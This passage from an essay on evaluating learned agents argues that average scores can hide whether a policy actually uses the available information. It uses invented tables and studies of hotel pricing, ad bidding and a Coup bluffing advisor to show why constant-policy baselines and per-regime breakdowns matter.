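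Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, recommend publishing a second number, from 0 to 1, that measures how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. If the nine regimes are the parts, the conditional learner gets 1. The constant learner still gets 0.95, because the formula gives almost no weight to a part whose score is far from the average. The constant learner's failure would be as easy to miss in this number as in the average.

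Many benchmarks already break down their scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counts 363 that report scores for some subset of the task and 91 that do not. But a breakdown by topic or difficulty may still mix degenerate and discriminative cases in every row, and readers can't tell whether it does unless each row also gives the score of the best restricted policy.

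### A model results table

The labelled partner from the first section, whom it pays to help only if good (4 points, against −2 if bad), makes a convenient example. Suppose a researcher trains a new agent in each of three regimes and obtains these invented results:

| Share of good partners | Best constant policy | Best conditional policy | Agent's score | Share of gap closed | Helps when label is "good" | Helps when label is "bad" |
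|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | undefined | 100% | 100% (probe only) |
| 90% | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 88% | 98% | 8% |

A real table would add the number of training runs and a measure of uncertainty. The rows indicate that the method learned to refuse bad partners when half of all partners were bad, but hardly at all when a tenth were. The average over the three regimes obscures this difference, because a score of 97% of the optimum suggests that the method has almost mastered the task.

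Other patterns of results permit other sentences. In the last column, X stands for the information named in the claim.

| Regime | Score | Probe | What one may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| degenerate | at the ceiling | not run | "The method finds an optimal policy where none needs to use X." |
| degenerate | far below the ceiling | any result | "The method misses even a good restricted policy, so its other failures may not be about X." |
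| discriminative | above the best restricted policy | output changes with X | "The agent uses X and scores higher for it." |
| discriminative | above the best restricted policy found | no change | "The agent beats the restricted policies tested." The true best may be higher, or the probe may have missed the response. |
| discriminative | at or below the best restricted policy | output changes with X | "The agent responds to X but does not profit from it." |
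| discriminative | at or below the best restricted policy | no change | "Training collapsed to a policy that ignores X in these runs." |
| gap unknown, only an oracle above | level with the best restricted policy | any result | "We found no gain from X and do not know whether one is available." |

### Hotel prices and bluffs

In the hotel simulation, Zhu and Chang trained agents to maximise revenue per available room. Three versions earned between 93.6 and 95.0. A fourth, which was also penalised for straying from the rival's usual pattern of prices, earned 108.1. The first three charged the lowest price in 13% to 23% of decisions, compared with about 5% for the rival. Zhu and Chang present this as a case where revenue can look acceptable while the pricing is wrong, but an evaluator who knew what revenue was attainable would have seen the problem from revenue too.

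They also compare the agents' overall distribution of prices with the rival's. The comparison is a useful description, but it can't show that an agent prices conditionally. An agent that ignored the date and its remaining rooms, and drew each price at random in the rival's proportions, would match the distribution almost perfectly. Splitting the results by situation would detect such an agent. One trained agent differed from the rival by 0.024 overall, on a scale from 0 to 2, but by 0.064 when it had few rooms left early in the selling period.

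Their second simulation is a better example of an agent that scores well but decides differently from the expert. The expert bids for advertising space and can see how much of the budget remains. An agent that can't see the budget, and always makes the expert's most likely bid, earns 0.475 per step to the expert's 0.482. Yet it makes the middle bid 60% of the time, compared with the expert's 43%, so its score is not evidence that it spreads its spending as the expert does. To show that the agent needs to vary its bids at all, we would also need the score of the best fixed bid.

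In a test on the card game Coup, a constant policy was right more often than a conditional one. Players claim to hold certain cards, truthfully or not. Anyone may challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) built an advisor that estimates the probability that a claim is true and recommends a challenge if that probability is low enough. Over 500 simulated games, its advice was right 57% of the time, while never challenging was right 82% of the time because most claims were true.

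Huynh also reports F1, which combines the share of challenges that are correct with the share of false claims challenged. The advisor scores 0.42, but a policy that never challenges always scores 0, so it is the wrong baseline for F1. Always challenging is the better constant policy, and it scores 2 × 0.18 / 1.18 ≈ 0.31 if 18% of claims are false. The best constant policy depends on the metric, so an evaluator has to find it for each one.

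The advisor does respond to the evidence. In a sample of 2,670 claims, it recommended challenging 942 true claims and failed to challenge 96 false ones. If 18% of these claims were false, it challenged about 80% of the false claims and 43% of the true ones. These rates are rough, because the same counts imply an accuracy of 61% instead of 57%. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the advisor's recommendations are conditional but less accurate than a constant answer.

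Huynh reports an F1 of 0.56 against mostly aggressive opponents and 0.28 against mostly honest ones, but the advisor's judgement may be equally good in both regimes. With the same 80% and 43% rates, it would score 0.57 if 30% of claims were false and 0.28 if 10% were. Reporting both rates for each mix of opponents would separate the advisor's behaviour from theirs.

### Three objections

Authors can choose regimes that favour their own method. Oh cites work on time-series forecasting in which selective reporting of datasets let the vast majority of methods look superior. Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing many populations and starting conditions, but they designed some of the opponents in their discriminative regimes.

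Designing a discriminative regime is fair in itself, because the regime rewards any method that learns to condition. It becomes unfair if rival methods fail for another reason, such as delayed rewards. Researchers can test for this with a degenerate regime that has the same delays. They can also publish the gap at every setting of the dial before training anything, and let someone else choose the settings for the final test. Even with these checks, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of opponent tested.

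Another objection is that real deployments may be degenerate, and often they are. A constant policy is then right and uses fewer resources. When Papamarkou and colleagues timed Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard programming problems, a full test run took a median of 0.3 seconds and a language model's opinion took 1.7 seconds, so it would make no sense to ask the model whether to run the tests. Repairs to large software projects are different, because a tenth of their test runs took more than 11 minutes.

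If the gap in the deployment is close to zero, the developer should use the constant policy and report doing so. The score is then good evidence that the system suits this job, but no evidence of what it would do if conditions changed. A constant policy can itself change the conditions. Huynh's simulated opponents follow scripts, so they bluff no more often when nobody challenges them. Human players would soon notice and bluff more, and never challenging would stop being a good policy.

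The last objection is that probes may present inputs the agent never meets in training. In the regime where every partner is good, it never sees a "bad" label. Its response to one shows how its network happens to generalise, and a refusal to help would not show that training had taught it to refuse. The same problem arises when changing one input creates an impossible combination, such as a spotless reputation with a record of refusals.

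Evaluators can reduce the problem by starting from situations recorded during play and changing one input to another value that also occurred in play. Zhu and Chang did something similar to measure how far the visible situation determined the rival's price. They grouped 300,000 recorded decisions by situation and kept only the groups with at least 30. This left out 39% of the decisions, so this kind of analysis can miss unusual behaviour in rare situations. If rare inputs matter for safety, it is worth testing them too and reporting those results separately, along with how often each input occurred in training.
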